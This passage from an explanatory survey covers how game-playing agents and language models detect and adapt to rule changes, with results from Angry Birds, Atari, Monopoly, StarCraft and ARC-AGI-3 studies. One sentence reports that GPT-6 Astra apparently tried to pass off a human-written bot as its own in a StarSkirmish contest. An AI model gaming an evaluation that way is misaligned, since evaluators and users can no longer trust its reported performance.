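| HYDRA | 83% | 9.9 | 25.1 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.5 | 26.3 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 19.5 |

OpenMIND was best at detecting changes but came fifth on points, behind BamBirds, which hardly ever detected one. Noticing a change and playing well after it are evidently different abilities, as Agent A illustrated in the invented Monopoly tournament.

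The points reflect an agent's skill at ordinary Angry Birds as well as its ability to adapt. BamBirds, which had won the standard competition in 2019, scored the most of the six agents on the levels with new objects, with 25.3 million points to CIMARRON's 24.0 million. But on the upside-down and recoloured levels it scored only 4.4 million to CIMARRON's 9.2 million. This suggests that CIMARRON coped better with those changes, but the results table doesn't include scores on ordinary levels, which are needed to work out how much either agent's performance fell.

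People, too, can sometimes adapt to a change without noticing it. *NovPhy (2023)*, a later Angry Birds test, measured human players' detection and adaptation separately. In one scenario, how well players adapted did not depend on whether they had detected the change. In three others, players who took longer to detect it tended to adapt less well.

### Easier Atari games

Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s have long been a standard test for reinforcement learning agents, which usually train on exactly the same game they are tested on. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the games without their source code by overwriting values in the simulated console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, certain memory cells hold the cars' movements, so writing the same number into all of them makes the cars travel in line.

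The researchers trained agents on the original games with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested them on altered versions without further training. They also trained new agents on the altered versions, and at least three people played both the original and altered games. The table shows average scores for some of the games.

| Game and change | PPO, original | Same agents, altered | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
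|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars move at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Boxing: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by watching the paddle. The PPO agents relied on this. When the opponent stood still, they missed balls they would otherwise have returned, and a clear win became a heavy defeat even though the rules had not changed.

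The results of agents trained on the altered games help explain the drops. In Pong these agents did very well, which shows that the altered game was playable and that the drop came from the old policy. In Kangaroo they scored nothing, just like the agents trained on the original. The original game gives points for punching enemies, and without enemies the agents found no other way to score. Their zero therefore reflects how PPO learns as much as it reflects the effect of a change.

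The human results in Pong are not strong evidence of adaptability. People scored −13.7 before the change and −12.2 after it, so they were losing badly both times. A player who has not learned to rely on the opponent's paddle is unlikely to do much worse when it stops moving.

### People and agents on simplified games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, focused on changes that should make a game easier. If an agent does worse at an easier game, greater difficulty cannot be the reason. The researchers tested several kinds of agent on 17 Atari games and about 30 variations. They also recruited about 130 people online, who each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15.

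People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation had a different maze. Most agents got much worse in most games. Even IMPALA, which declined less than the other agents that learned directly from the screen, lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15. Its average score over the wider set of variations was still above the human experts' level, so an agent can lose a large share of its performance and still play well.

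Some agents received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed.

Delfosse and colleagues picked these variations partly because most agents did badly on them and the researchers expected people to do well, so the ten games out of 15 are not an estimate of how often changes defeat an agent. The human players could also learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' parameters stayed fixed. The study thus compares human adaptation with the agents' robustness. It shows that the trained policies were fragile, but not how fast the agents would have recovered with further training.

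### Larger and smaller drops

The size of the drop also depends on the games, the agents and the measure. A common measure subtracts the score of random play, because a change can make a game easier or harder for everyone. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, define the performance change as

[(*S*_mod − *R*_mod) − (*S*_org − *R*_org)] / |*S*_org − *R*_org|

where *S* is the agent's score, *R* is the score of random play, and the labels stand for the modified and original games. In the altered version of Pong, random play scores −20.1. If it scores about the same in the original, the agent's lead over random play shrinks from 36.1 points to 7.5, a performance change of −79%.

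JAXtari is a set of Atari games rewritten from scratch so that researchers can change the rules in the code instead of overwriting memory. In tests on 15 of these games, PPO agents got worse under most modifications and improved under a few. These October 2026 results are evidence that the problem persists in PPO, though PPO dates from 2017.

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, from the same month, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) found much smaller drops. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari variations of ten. Agents that received each object's position on the screen lost 30% or 62% of their performance, depending on the type of network. A new agent, ORBiT, received positions relative to the player's character and lost 4%, but an ordinary PPO agent that learned from pixels lost only 7%. Such an agent did far worse in the Pong and Boxing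 tests, so no single percentage measures the fragility of reinforcement learning in general.

ORBiT's advantage was clearest when the researchers shifted the whole picture. It lost about 1%, while the pixel-based agent lost 88%. When everything on the screen moves ten pixels to the right, the distances from the player's character stay the same, so ORBiT receives the same input. ORBiT is robust to this change because its designers foresaw that pictures might shift. Their design would not help if the character began to move left when the agent pressed right.

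### When a result says little about adaptation

A change stays novel only until an agent's developers have seen it. Kejriwal and Thomas periodically release a few of the novelties they have used, which helps teams improve, and then evaluate the teams on the rest. Peng and colleagues tested their Monopoly agent in GNOME and never learned which changes it had missed, so they could not tailor the agent to those changes. HackAtari's variations are public, and Delfosse and colleagues (2025) warn that future agents may overfit to them, in which case a good score would no longer show that an agent can handle a surprise.

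Weak play before the change makes a drop hard to see. In four-player Monopoly, equally good players each win 25% of their games on average. An agent that wins 26% before a change and 25% after it has lost little, because it had almost no advantage over its opponents to begin with. Xue (2024), in *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*, makes the related point that without a baseline from before the change, an experimenter cannot tell poor adaptation from a basic inability to do the task, or real adaptation from luck.

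Some changes also need no response, such as giving Boardwalk and Park Place the same new colour in Monopoly. Peng and colleagues found that their agent's win rate did not always fall when it failed to detect a change. A win rate can even rise after a change. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that another Monopoly agent won 76% of its ordinary games but 94% under one group of changes. We cannot credit that rise to adaptation without knowing how well a non-adaptive copy of the agent would have done.

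The best comparison would include a frozen copy of the tested agent, to show what happens without adaptation, and an agent trained on the changed game from the beginning, like Rerun in Dota 2. If the frozen copy wins 20% of its games, the tested agent 50% and the newly trained one 60%, the tested agent has closed three-quarters of the gap. If all three win 60%, the change required no adaptation, so the test doesn't measure it. Delfosse and colleagues likewise caution in JAXtari that some modifications don't make meaningful tests because they also alter the game's aim or difficulty.

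### The same test in StarCraft

A StarCraft version of GNOME's protocol would begin with an agent that plays ordinary StarCraft II well against a fixed set of opponents. A separate team would secretly prepare changes to the game, which could alter a unit's damage, cost or speed. Blizzard's real patches would be unsuitable because the agent's developers could read about them. A new unit would be harder to test fairly because the agent might be unable to perceive it.

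The opponents should use strategies that the change does not affect, or already know the new rules. Otherwise the change might hurt them more than it hurts the agent, and the agent's win ratio could rise even if it had learned nothing. AlphaStar would also need a way to signal a suspected rule change, which it currently lacks.

A single 40-game tournament would be too short. An experimenter needs about 200 games before the change and 200 after it to distinguish a win ratio of 60% from one of 50% by two standard errors. Repeating the tournament could supply enough games. Some tournaments should contain no change, as in the Angry Birds competition, to measure how often the agent raises a false alarm.

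The experimenters would also have to decide whether the agent may learn during the tournament. With its parameters fixed, as they were on Battle.net, AlphaStar could show only robustness. To test adaptation between games, the experimenters would have to keep training it during the tournament, on a few dozen games instead of the enormous number it had in the league.

Two more comparisons would help test Kejriwal and Thomas's claim. In the first, some tournaments would keep the same rules, but the opponents would switch to a strategy the agent had never met. If agents that handle new strategies well also tend to handle new rules well, that would support the idea that one ability carries over to the other. The second would repeat the tournaments with chess agents, using rule changes that hurt a frozen agent's performance about as much as the StarCraft changes do. Otherwise, a StarCraft agent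 might seem more adaptable merely because it faced milder changes.

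## Agents built to detect and adapt to changes

AlphaStar and AlphaZero do not learn during a match. Some researchers have designed agents that do, usually by giving them an explicit model of the game. The agents compare this model with what happens and correct it when the two disagree. To do this, an agent has to notice that a prediction has failed (detection), work out what changed (characterisation), and revise its model or policy (adaptation, which some papers call accommodation).

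If a third die is added to Monopoly, an agent that can see the dice detects the change on the first roll, because it expected two numbers and got three. An agent that sees only how far each player moves has to wait for a total above 12, which two dice cannot produce. Three dice add up to 13 or more in 56 of 216 cases, so this takes about four rolls on average, or one round with four players.

An agent may take longer to characterise the change. A move of 13 squares could also come from two dice with more than six sides. Two ten-sided dice move a player 11 squares on average, close to the 10.5 squares of three ordinary dice. Only a total of 2, 19 or 20 would prove that the dice were ten-sided, and two such dice produce these totals in 4% of rolls.

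Once the agent knows about the third die, it still has to find out that railroads are now worth more. If it plans each move with a model of the game, it can correct the odds in the model and use them in its next decision, but if its strategy is stored in a neural network's parameters, it has to train again.

### Goal-driven autonomy in StarCraft

Researchers applied a version of this idea to StarCraft nine years before AlphaStar. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) proposed a framework for agents that reason about their own goals. *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010) describes EISBot, which uses this framework to play the Protoss race in the original StarCraft.

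In this framework, the agent's plan includes both actions and expectations about the game. When an expectation fails, the agent records a discrepancy, looks for an explanation and adopts a new goal. For example, EISBot may spot a Lurker egg, which will hatch into a unit that can hide from view. It records an unexpected type of unit, concludes that the opponent is building hidden units, and adopts the goal of building units that can detect them.

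Weber and colleagues wrote all of EISBot's discrepancies, explanations and goals in advance. EISBot reacts to five kinds of discrepancy: a new type of enemy unit, a new type of enemy building, a new enemy base, an attack, and a shift in the relative size of the armies. It has seven explanations for them, such as "opponent is building air units", and four types of goal: to switch strategy, expand, attack or retreat.

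None of these surprises is a rule change. A "new" type of unit is one that EISBot has not yet seen in the current match, and its programmers knew about every type. If a patch halved the damage dealt by EISBot's own soldiers, its army would shrink faster than usual, and the bot could detect that the opponent now had the larger force. It might then retreat, but it could not conclude that its soldiers had become weaker, because that is not one of its seven explanations.

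EISBot won 73% of 300 games against StarCraft's built-in AI. On a public server it won 37 of 100 games against people and ranked above 48% of the players there. Weber and colleagues say the best illustration of its ability to adapt is that two people beat EISBot and then lost their next game to it. But they describe no way for it to learn between games, and a bot that wins 37% of the time will win some rematches without learning from the first game.

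Writing the lists by hand takes a lot of work. *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy* (2012) describes the framework as requiring "substantial domain engineering" and proposes that agents learn from demonstrations instead.

### Planning with a model that can be corrected

The planning agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* came out of DARPA's SAIL-ON programme and plays Monopoly in GNOME. It looks only one action ahead, because dice, cards and other players make longer plans unreliable, and scores the resulting state *s* as

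*V*(*s*) = *M*_assets + *R*_short + *R*_long + *M*_monopoly

*M*_assets is the value of the agent's unmortgaged property. *R*_short is the rent the agent expects to receive over the next five turns, minus the rent it expects to pay, and *R*_long is the same for five laps of the board. *M*_monopoly is the rent the agent could earn by completing and developing its most promising colour group, halved for each property in the group that the agent does not own.

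These terms depend on quantities that the agent keeps up to date, such as rents, prices and the number of properties in each group. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, an agent that owns it but not Park Place no longer has to halve Boardwalk's potential rent, so it immediately rates building there more highly.

The simulator tells the agent some of these values directly. It has to infer others from events, for example by selling a property and seeing how much money it gets. It infers extra dice or extra sides from the rolls. To recognise a loaded die, it combines its earlier beliefs with the observed rolls. If its earlier beliefs count as *m* imaginary rolls of each face, and face *i* has come up *n*ᵢ times in *N* real rolls, its estimate is

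*p*ᵢ = (*n*ᵢ + *m*) / (*N* + 6*m*)

If *m* = 10 and the agent sees 15 sixes in 30 rolls, it estimates the chance of a six at 25/90, or about 28%. This is well above the normal 17% but far below the 50% it observed, so a short run of luck does not mislead it much.

The agent uses the corrected odds to calculate *R*_short, but it calculates *R*_long as if players were equally likely to land on any property. As the paper describes it, a third die would not affect *R*_long, even though players with three dice stop at fewer properties per lap. An agent can characterise a change correctly and still only partly adapt to it.

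An outside team tested the agent in trials of 100 games against three simple programs, with one hidden change in each trial. The agent won 76% of ordinary games. The table shows its results and those of the best competing agent after the changes.

| Type of change | Detected | Games won | Games won by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
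| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent failed to detect about two-thirds of the harder representation changes, such as moving properties around the board, yet won about 80% of those games. Perhaps these changes did little harm, or perhaps the agent read the new positions from the simulator and used them without reporting a change. With hard class changes, such as new kinds of property or action, it won only slightly more than 25% of games, the average player's share. A fixed scoring formula is also most likely to lack a relevant term when a change introduces something of a new kind.

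### Working backwards from a surprise

The same research groups, at Tufts and Arizona State universities, later developed a more general way to characterise changes. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) wrote the rules of Monopoly in a logic language. A program called a solver can use these rules to predict the result of an action, or to find which version of a rule would explain a result.

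Their example is the fine for leaving jail. A player with $500 pays the usual $50, so the agent predicts that the player will have $450, but the player turns out to have $477. The agent then removes the $50 fine from its rules, allows any fine *f* from $1 to $500, and asks the solver which values agree with the observation. Only one does:

500 − *f* = 477, so *f* = 23

The agent puts the new fine into its model and uses the model to simulate a few moves ahead before each decision.

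This works because the designers decided in advance that the fine might change and what range of values it could take. Suppose the fine stays at $50 but the bank starts giving $27 to every player who leaves jail. The player in the example would again end up with $477, and a module that can vary only the fine would again estimate it at $23. Its predictions would then be wrong for players who leave by rolling doubles, because they pay no fine but would still receive the $27.

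*An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the agent, which had a separate detector for each type of change and could not explicitly handle several changes at once. It would probably notice a third die quickly, because in the designers' own tests it detected "new entities", a category that includes extra dice, after 0.13 games on average. Changes to the effects of actions took 2.6 games to detect, since they stay hidden until somebody performs the action.

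The agent may miss some changes because it does not try actions just to see whether they still work. For example, a player who has built a hotel is usually winning and has no reason to sell it, so the agent may never find out that the selling price has changed.

An outside team tested the 2023 version on more than 60 hidden changes, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent detected every change in eight of nine categories and 80% of those in the ninth, with no false alarms. Its win rate changed by less than seven percentage points in every category. An earlier outside evaluation of the 2022 version found detection rates of 31%, 72% and 23% in three categories, but the two evaluations classified changes differently, so their results cannot be compared to measure progress.

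Thai and colleagues replaced the solver, which could be very slow, with a faster Python program for the outside evaluation. The near-perfect 2023 scores therefore don't test the solver either.

Their own experiments included the comparison that many studies lack, a copy of the agent that could not adapt.

| Type of change | Adaptive agent | Non-adaptive copy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 83% | 76% |
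| Relations between things, such as properties that players must improve together | 82% | 68% |
| Interactions between players, such as loans | 90% | 73% |

The differences of 7 to 17 percentage points are good evidence that adapting helped. But the copy still won at least 68% of its games, so much of the adaptive agent's success came from ordinary skill at Monopoly.

### When a step of the plan stops working

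A model is little help if the agent does not know what a new object does. *RAPid-Learn* addresses this by combining planning with trial and error. Its agent has to make a pogo stick, which requires wood and rubber, in a 12 by 12 grid inspired by Minecraft. It starts with a list of actions, each with its required conditions and expected effects, and a standard planner puts them in order.

In one test, rubber now comes only from a new kind of tree, and only if the agent places a tap in front of the tree. The agent follows its old plan until the "extract rubber" step produces no rubber. It then uses reinforcement learning to find a replacement for that step. It receives 1,000 points for reaching a situation from which the planner can complete the task, loses 350 points for reaching a situation it was aiming for but from which it can no longer finish, and loses one point for any other step. After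 learning the replacement, it returns to its plan.

The researchers compared this method with agents that had learned the whole task by reinforcement learning and kept training after the change. The table shows one version of RAPid-Learn and the faster of the two comparison agents.

| Change | Steps to adapt, RAPid-Learn | Success afterwards | Steps to adapt, comparison agent | Success afterwards |
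|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 | 95% | Did not learn | – |
| Cutting trees requires an axe that the agent must fetch | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| The agent already has an axe and water but needs to use both | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
| Trees yield planks only if the agent scrapes them | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

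RAPid-Learn adapted 10 to 44 times faster in the four cases that both agents solved, because it had to relearn only one or two steps. It also had help from the game, which provided the names of new objects and a set of new actions, such as "place tree tap" and "approach rubber tree". It tried the new actions more often than others, but had to infer when to use them.

The method handles only changes that make a step fail. Adding a third die to Monopoly would not trigger it, since players could still roll, move and buy. Putting rubber in a chest beside the agent's starting position would not trigger it either, because the old plan would still work.

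### Retraining in imagination

An agent with a neural network policy can use a corrected rule to generate practice games, though it cannot use the rule directly. Peng and colleagues proposed this for Monopoly. Their agent stores facts, such as who owns a property, in a knowledge graph, a network of statements that each link two things by a relation. A second graph holds the rules as conditions, an action and a result. For example, a player who rolls five on Baltic Avenue moves to Vermont Avenue.

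When the rules predict the next state badly, the agent searches for a small repair. It can add a condition to a rule, remove one, or add a new rule. It would then play imaginary games under the repaired rules between real moves and train on the results.

Peng and colleagues tested only parts of this system. An outside team gave the agent hidden changes, with only the warning that any rule or feature of the board might be different. It detected 73.8% of them, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms.

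A separate experiment raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut the rent of some to nothing. The agent's win rate against a rule-based opponent fell from about 48% to about 25%. With further training, the agent recovered to about 50%, faster than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent did. But it trained on the real changed game, not on imagined ones. After 200 turns of play, the rule-learning part predicted the next state much better than random guessing, but never perfectly.

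Balloch, one of Peng's co-authors, later tested retraining in imagination from start to finish with an agent called WorldCloner. It stores each rule with the range of situations where it applies. If it sees the same effect in a situation just outside the range, it widens the range. If it sees a different effect inside the range, it splits the range and adds a new rule. Either update takes one observation. WorldCloner treats two failures in a row as a sign of change, then trains its policy on a mixture of 60% real and 40% imaginary experience.

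In the tests, the agent had to reach a goal on a grid of 8 by 8 squares. In one test, a door that used to open with a yellow key suddenly needed a blue one. WorldCloner tried the yellow key and dropped its old rule when the door didn't open. The policy then learned from the imaginary games that standing at the door with the yellow key was useless, so it explored until it found the blue key.

Balloch compared WorldCloner with PPO, which has no model of its world, and DreamerV2, which learns a neural network model of its world and trains its policy entirely on experience simulated by that model.

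| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door needs a different key | 2,250,000 steps | 530,000 steps | 980,000 steps |
| Lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | 139,000 steps | Did not adapt | 83,000 steps |
| Lava becomes deadly, which closes a shortcut | 2,080,000 steps | 1,050,000 steps | 1,070,000 steps |

WorldCloner beat PPO every time. DreamerV2 learned about the key in about half as many steps as WorldCloner, but it needed over 200 times as many policy updates. DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the safe lava because it never stepped on the lava, so its model kept predicting disaster there. These results are averages of only three runs, which varied a lot.

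Even WorldCloner, which could correct a rule after one observation, took almost a million steps to adapt to a different key in a tiny world. A planner could have used the corrected rule immediately. Learning what has changed may therefore be a small part of adapting for an agent whose policy is a neural network.

In other experiments in the dissertation, Balloch tried to make the remaining learning more efficient. Across 11 ways of exploring, agents adapted best when their exploration was random or deliberately varied, though the exploration method mattered much less when the change made the task harder. A method called DOPS trains the world model and the policy on different selections of past experience. When a simulated walking robot's thighs became shorter, DOPS adapted about 1.5 times as fast as an agent that selected its experience evenly, but no faster than an existing method, Curious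 Replay.

### Who supplied the concepts?

One objection is that these agents succeed because their designers gave them the terms they needed to describe the change. The jail-fine module already had a number called "penalty" and only had to find its new value. RAPid-Learn received names for new objects and actions. WorldCloner received the colour and position of every object, so it could easily form a rule about a blue key.

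A defender can reply that people also rely on earlier concepts. Someone learning a house rule for Monopoly already understands dice, money, debts and fines. Balloch cites evidence that reusing knowledge is critical when humans adapt, and it would be strange to require an agent to start without any knowledge.

The reply justifies giving an agent concepts, but some sets of concepts cover many more changes than others. A module for the jail fine covers one change, while general concepts such as "payment", "player" and "condition" could express thousands, including many that no designer had thought of. The outside evaluations are useful here because the evaluators kept the particular changes secret from the designers.

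A harder test would use a change that the agent cannot represent. For example, if rents started to depend on the order in which players bought their properties, they would seem random to an agent that keeps no record of that order. A person might not remember the order either, but could start writing it down once they suspected it mattered.

*RAPid-Learn* provides some evidence that an agent can learn to do things its vocabulary of symbols can't describe. The agent had to stand one block away from the rubber tree before placing the tap, and it learned to do this by trial and error even though it had no symbol for "one block away". It did not acquire a new symbol that its planner could use elsewhere, and the researchers left that problem to future work.

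Language models have a far broader vocabulary than any of these agents, but this does not make them adapt reliably. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) secretly changed computer tasks so that a previously successful strategy would fail, for instance by making a folder read-only. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%. Telling the models about the change recovered much of the loss. The models often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out the cause, so a broad vocabulary is evidently not enough to characterise a change.

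### Adaptability at a lower level of play

The agents that adapt to changed rules have shown it in simpler games than StarCraft II, or against weaker opposition than AlphaStar faced.

| Agent | Game | Level of play | Changes in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Above 99.8% of rated human players | New opponents, and at most a minor patch |
| EISBot | StarCraft | Above 48% of players on one server | New opponents |
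| Planning agent (2021) | Monopoly | Won 76% of games against three simple programs | Hidden changes to the game |
| Peng and colleagues' agent | Monopoly | Won about 48% of games against a rule-based program | Hidden changes, prices and rents |
| RAPid-Learn | Crafting on a 12 by 12 grid | Usually completed the task | New objects, actions and effects |
| WorldCloner | Navigation on an 8 by 8 grid | Found short routes to the goal | Keys and lava |

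The Monopoly agents did not play people in these tests, so their results are not directly comparable with AlphaStar's. Luck also limits how often even an excellent Monopoly player can win. Still, none of these experiments shows that an agent can play as skillfully as AlphaStar and also revise its knowledge of the rules.

The two kinds of agent also have nearly opposite weaknesses. AlphaStar practised against hundreds of opponents, but under stable rules. Thai and colleagues write that their Monopoly agent cannot detect changes in its opponents' behaviour because it does not model their strategies, and they see the most room for improvement here.

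Comparing predictions with events would be much harder in StarCraft. In Monopoly, if a player has $477 instead of the predicted $450, that is clear evidence that something about the payment has changed. If an enemy unit in StarCraft survives a shot that should have killed it, a patch may have weakened the gun, but the opponent may also have bought better armour out of sight. An agent could find out by firing at one of its own units, whose armour it knows, but it would have to think of the experiment and take time to run it during a battle.

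Writing down the rules would be another obstacle. Balloch has applied WorldCloner's rule learner only to small worlds with no randomness, where the software labels every object. Balloch expects a system with complex continuous motion to need a very large number of rules.

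## Language models in StarCraft and in games with unknown rules

Engineers built nearly all the agents discussed so far for one game or a family of similar games. The general game players were an exception, but they needed a complete description of the rules. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a wide range of text and then from practice on tasks such as programming, so they bring concepts like "damage" and "forbidden" to games they weren't trained to play.

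A language model can learn about a new rule by reading a patch's release notes, which AlphaStar's network has no input for. It can also put a guess about an unfamiliar rule into words, or write a program to test the guess. Its parameters stay fixed during play, as AlphaStar's did, but it can adapt without retraining by writing "the blue key now opens the door" in its notes and reading them before each later move. The notes serve as a model of the game, which the language model can correct by editing them.

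Broad training also makes it harder to tell what is new to a model. The training data of a leading language model probably includes a lot of text about StarCraft. If an experimenter secretly altered a unit, the change would contradict that text.

### Playing StarCraft directly

Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* (September 2026) reports on 171 matches in which language models played each other at Brood War, the expansion of the original StarCraft. The models issued commands through coding agents, programs that let a model run software and start helper copies of itself. Swerdlow entered some models several times with different amounts of reasoning. The ten highest-ranked entrants played 18 games each, and the total of 171 fits a tournament in which 19 entrants all played each other once (19 × 18 / 2).

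OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games at the highest reasoning setting listed, but Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level. The best models could not build complex armies or defend against simple attacks, and Swerdlow thinks a beginner using a cannon rush would have won every game. The win rates cannot confirm this, because they only compare the models with one another.

Much of the difficulty came from having to play in real time. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and lost while they were still thinking. In one game, Grok 4.6 produced 11,138 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) but issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a combat unit. Some models gained an advantage by sending a single worker to harass the enemy's base. Their opponents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond while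 everything else stood idle.

The results for two OpenAI models show how reasoning and speed pull against each other.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Actions per minute | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 25.7 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 17.2 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 12.6 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 18.1 | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 10.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 8.0 | 61% |

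Astra won more often when it reasoned more, although it acted only half as often. Sol did worst at the highest setting, but with 18 games per entry, chance could explain the differences among its three results. All these action rates are very low for StarCraft, where professionals perform hundreds of actions per minute.

Poor coordination was another weakness. OpenAI's models often assigned the economy, army production and fighting to separate helpers that hardly communicated, so the fighting helper sent each new soldier straight into battle alone. When Swerdlow helped direct the agents in other games, they timed their attacks much better. Some of their weakness therefore seems to come from trouble organising play under time pressure rather than ignorance of StarCraft.

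### Writing a StarCraft program in an hour

A model can avoid the time pressure by writing a program, or bot, that plays for it. In StarSkirmish v0.2, from October 2026, McPheeters gave each of nine models an hour to write a C++ bot that plays Protoss against Protoss in Brood War. Each model started with a bot that only gathered minerals, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, and two software libraries for simulating fights and analysing maps. It could play practice games, read reports on them, and revise its code, but it had no internet access.

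Each model did this five times. Each finished bot then played 13 opponents, with six games against each opponent on each of three maps. Ten of the opponents were competitive bots written by people. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average win rate, but its bots won only 7% of their games, or about 19 out of 270, against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. Astra and two other high-scoring models started playing these bots early in the hour, while they were still losing to them. Three weaker models rarely or never played them. But Claude Fable 5.1 reached a win rate of 37%, close to third place, after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. A model that programs better may also choose better practice opponents, so the effect of practice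 itself is unclear from these nine models. Assigning practice opponents at random could isolate that effect.

The hour limit probably lowers the scores. McPheeters, who describes the previous version in *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), writes that the best models now benefit significantly from longer reasoning, and plans tests that allow it. The maps probably raise the scores, since all three are for two players and McPheeters considers real bot tournaments significantly harder. The scores measure programming ability as well as understanding of StarCraft. They correlate with results on olympiad programming problems in C++, but barely with a broad index of AI ability.

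*An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that Astra tried to replace its own bot with a human-written one in a StarSkirmish contest.

During the practice hour, the system adapts to unfamiliar opponents, because the model can lose to a new strategy, read the report and rewrite its code. Similarly, in LLM Skirmish, another strategy game played by model-written code, four of the five models wrote better scripts in round 5, after seeing earlier results, than in round 1. But once the practice hour in StarSkirmish ends, the bot's code is fixed. If somebody changed a unit's damage after that, the bot could respond only if the model had already programmed a response.

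### StarCraft II as text

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on StarCraft II by presenting the game as text. The model reads a list of units, buildings and resources and replies with commands for particular units. It can play all three races. Earlier tests either limited models to small battles or used scripts to carry out their general decisions.

The StarEvolve agent has a planner that chooses a general command, such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor that translates it into exact instructions. Verifiers check both and send back errors for correction. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, the full system won 55% of 60 games against the built-in AI at "Very Hard", the hardest level at which the AI does not cheat. Removing parts of the system had a large effect.

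| Planner | Verifiers | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 55% |
| No | Yes | 40% |
| Yes | No | 37% |
| No | No | 2% |

Without this support, the model won one game in 60. When Shen and colleagues trained it further on selected moves from winning games, the full system's win rate rose to 73%, and the share of its commands that the game could execute rose from 48% to 85%. That training makes the model more of a StarCraft specialist, like StarWM, so its results are weaker evidence of what a general-purpose model can do.

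The built-in AI is also a much easier opponent than the people AlphaStar faced. The agent acted about every 1.5 seconds of game time and used over 1,000 tokens per decision, so the game presumably paused for each one.

A text interface could help with some patches. The model's input describes its possible actions and gives the price of each building, so it could include an updated price. But the planner's verifier checks commands against expert-supplied rules of good play, and it would keep enforcing a rule even if a patch made it bad advice.

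### Games that come without instructions

Language models do far better in a test that has no time pressure and doesn't tell them the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. François Chollet, who distinguished surprising a system from surprising its developer, co-founded the foundation. The model's prompt contains only the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for replying.

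On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

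The scoring rewards learning from few actions. Let *h*ₗ be the number of actions that a fairly efficient human player needed for level *l*, and *a*ₗ the number the agent used. If the agent completes the level, it scores

*S*ₗ = min(1.15, (*h*ₗ / *a*ₗ)²)

in the form that *Memento 3* (2026) gives. The square makes waste expensive, since an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize also stops an agent that uses more than five times the human median.

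Later levels count for more. If a game has *n* levels and the agent completes the first *k*, its score for the game is the smaller of

(Σₗ *l* · *S*ₗ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) and (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

where levels that the agent did not complete score zero. The right-hand quantity stops very efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished later ones. The overall result is the average over all games. Here is an invented game with five levels:

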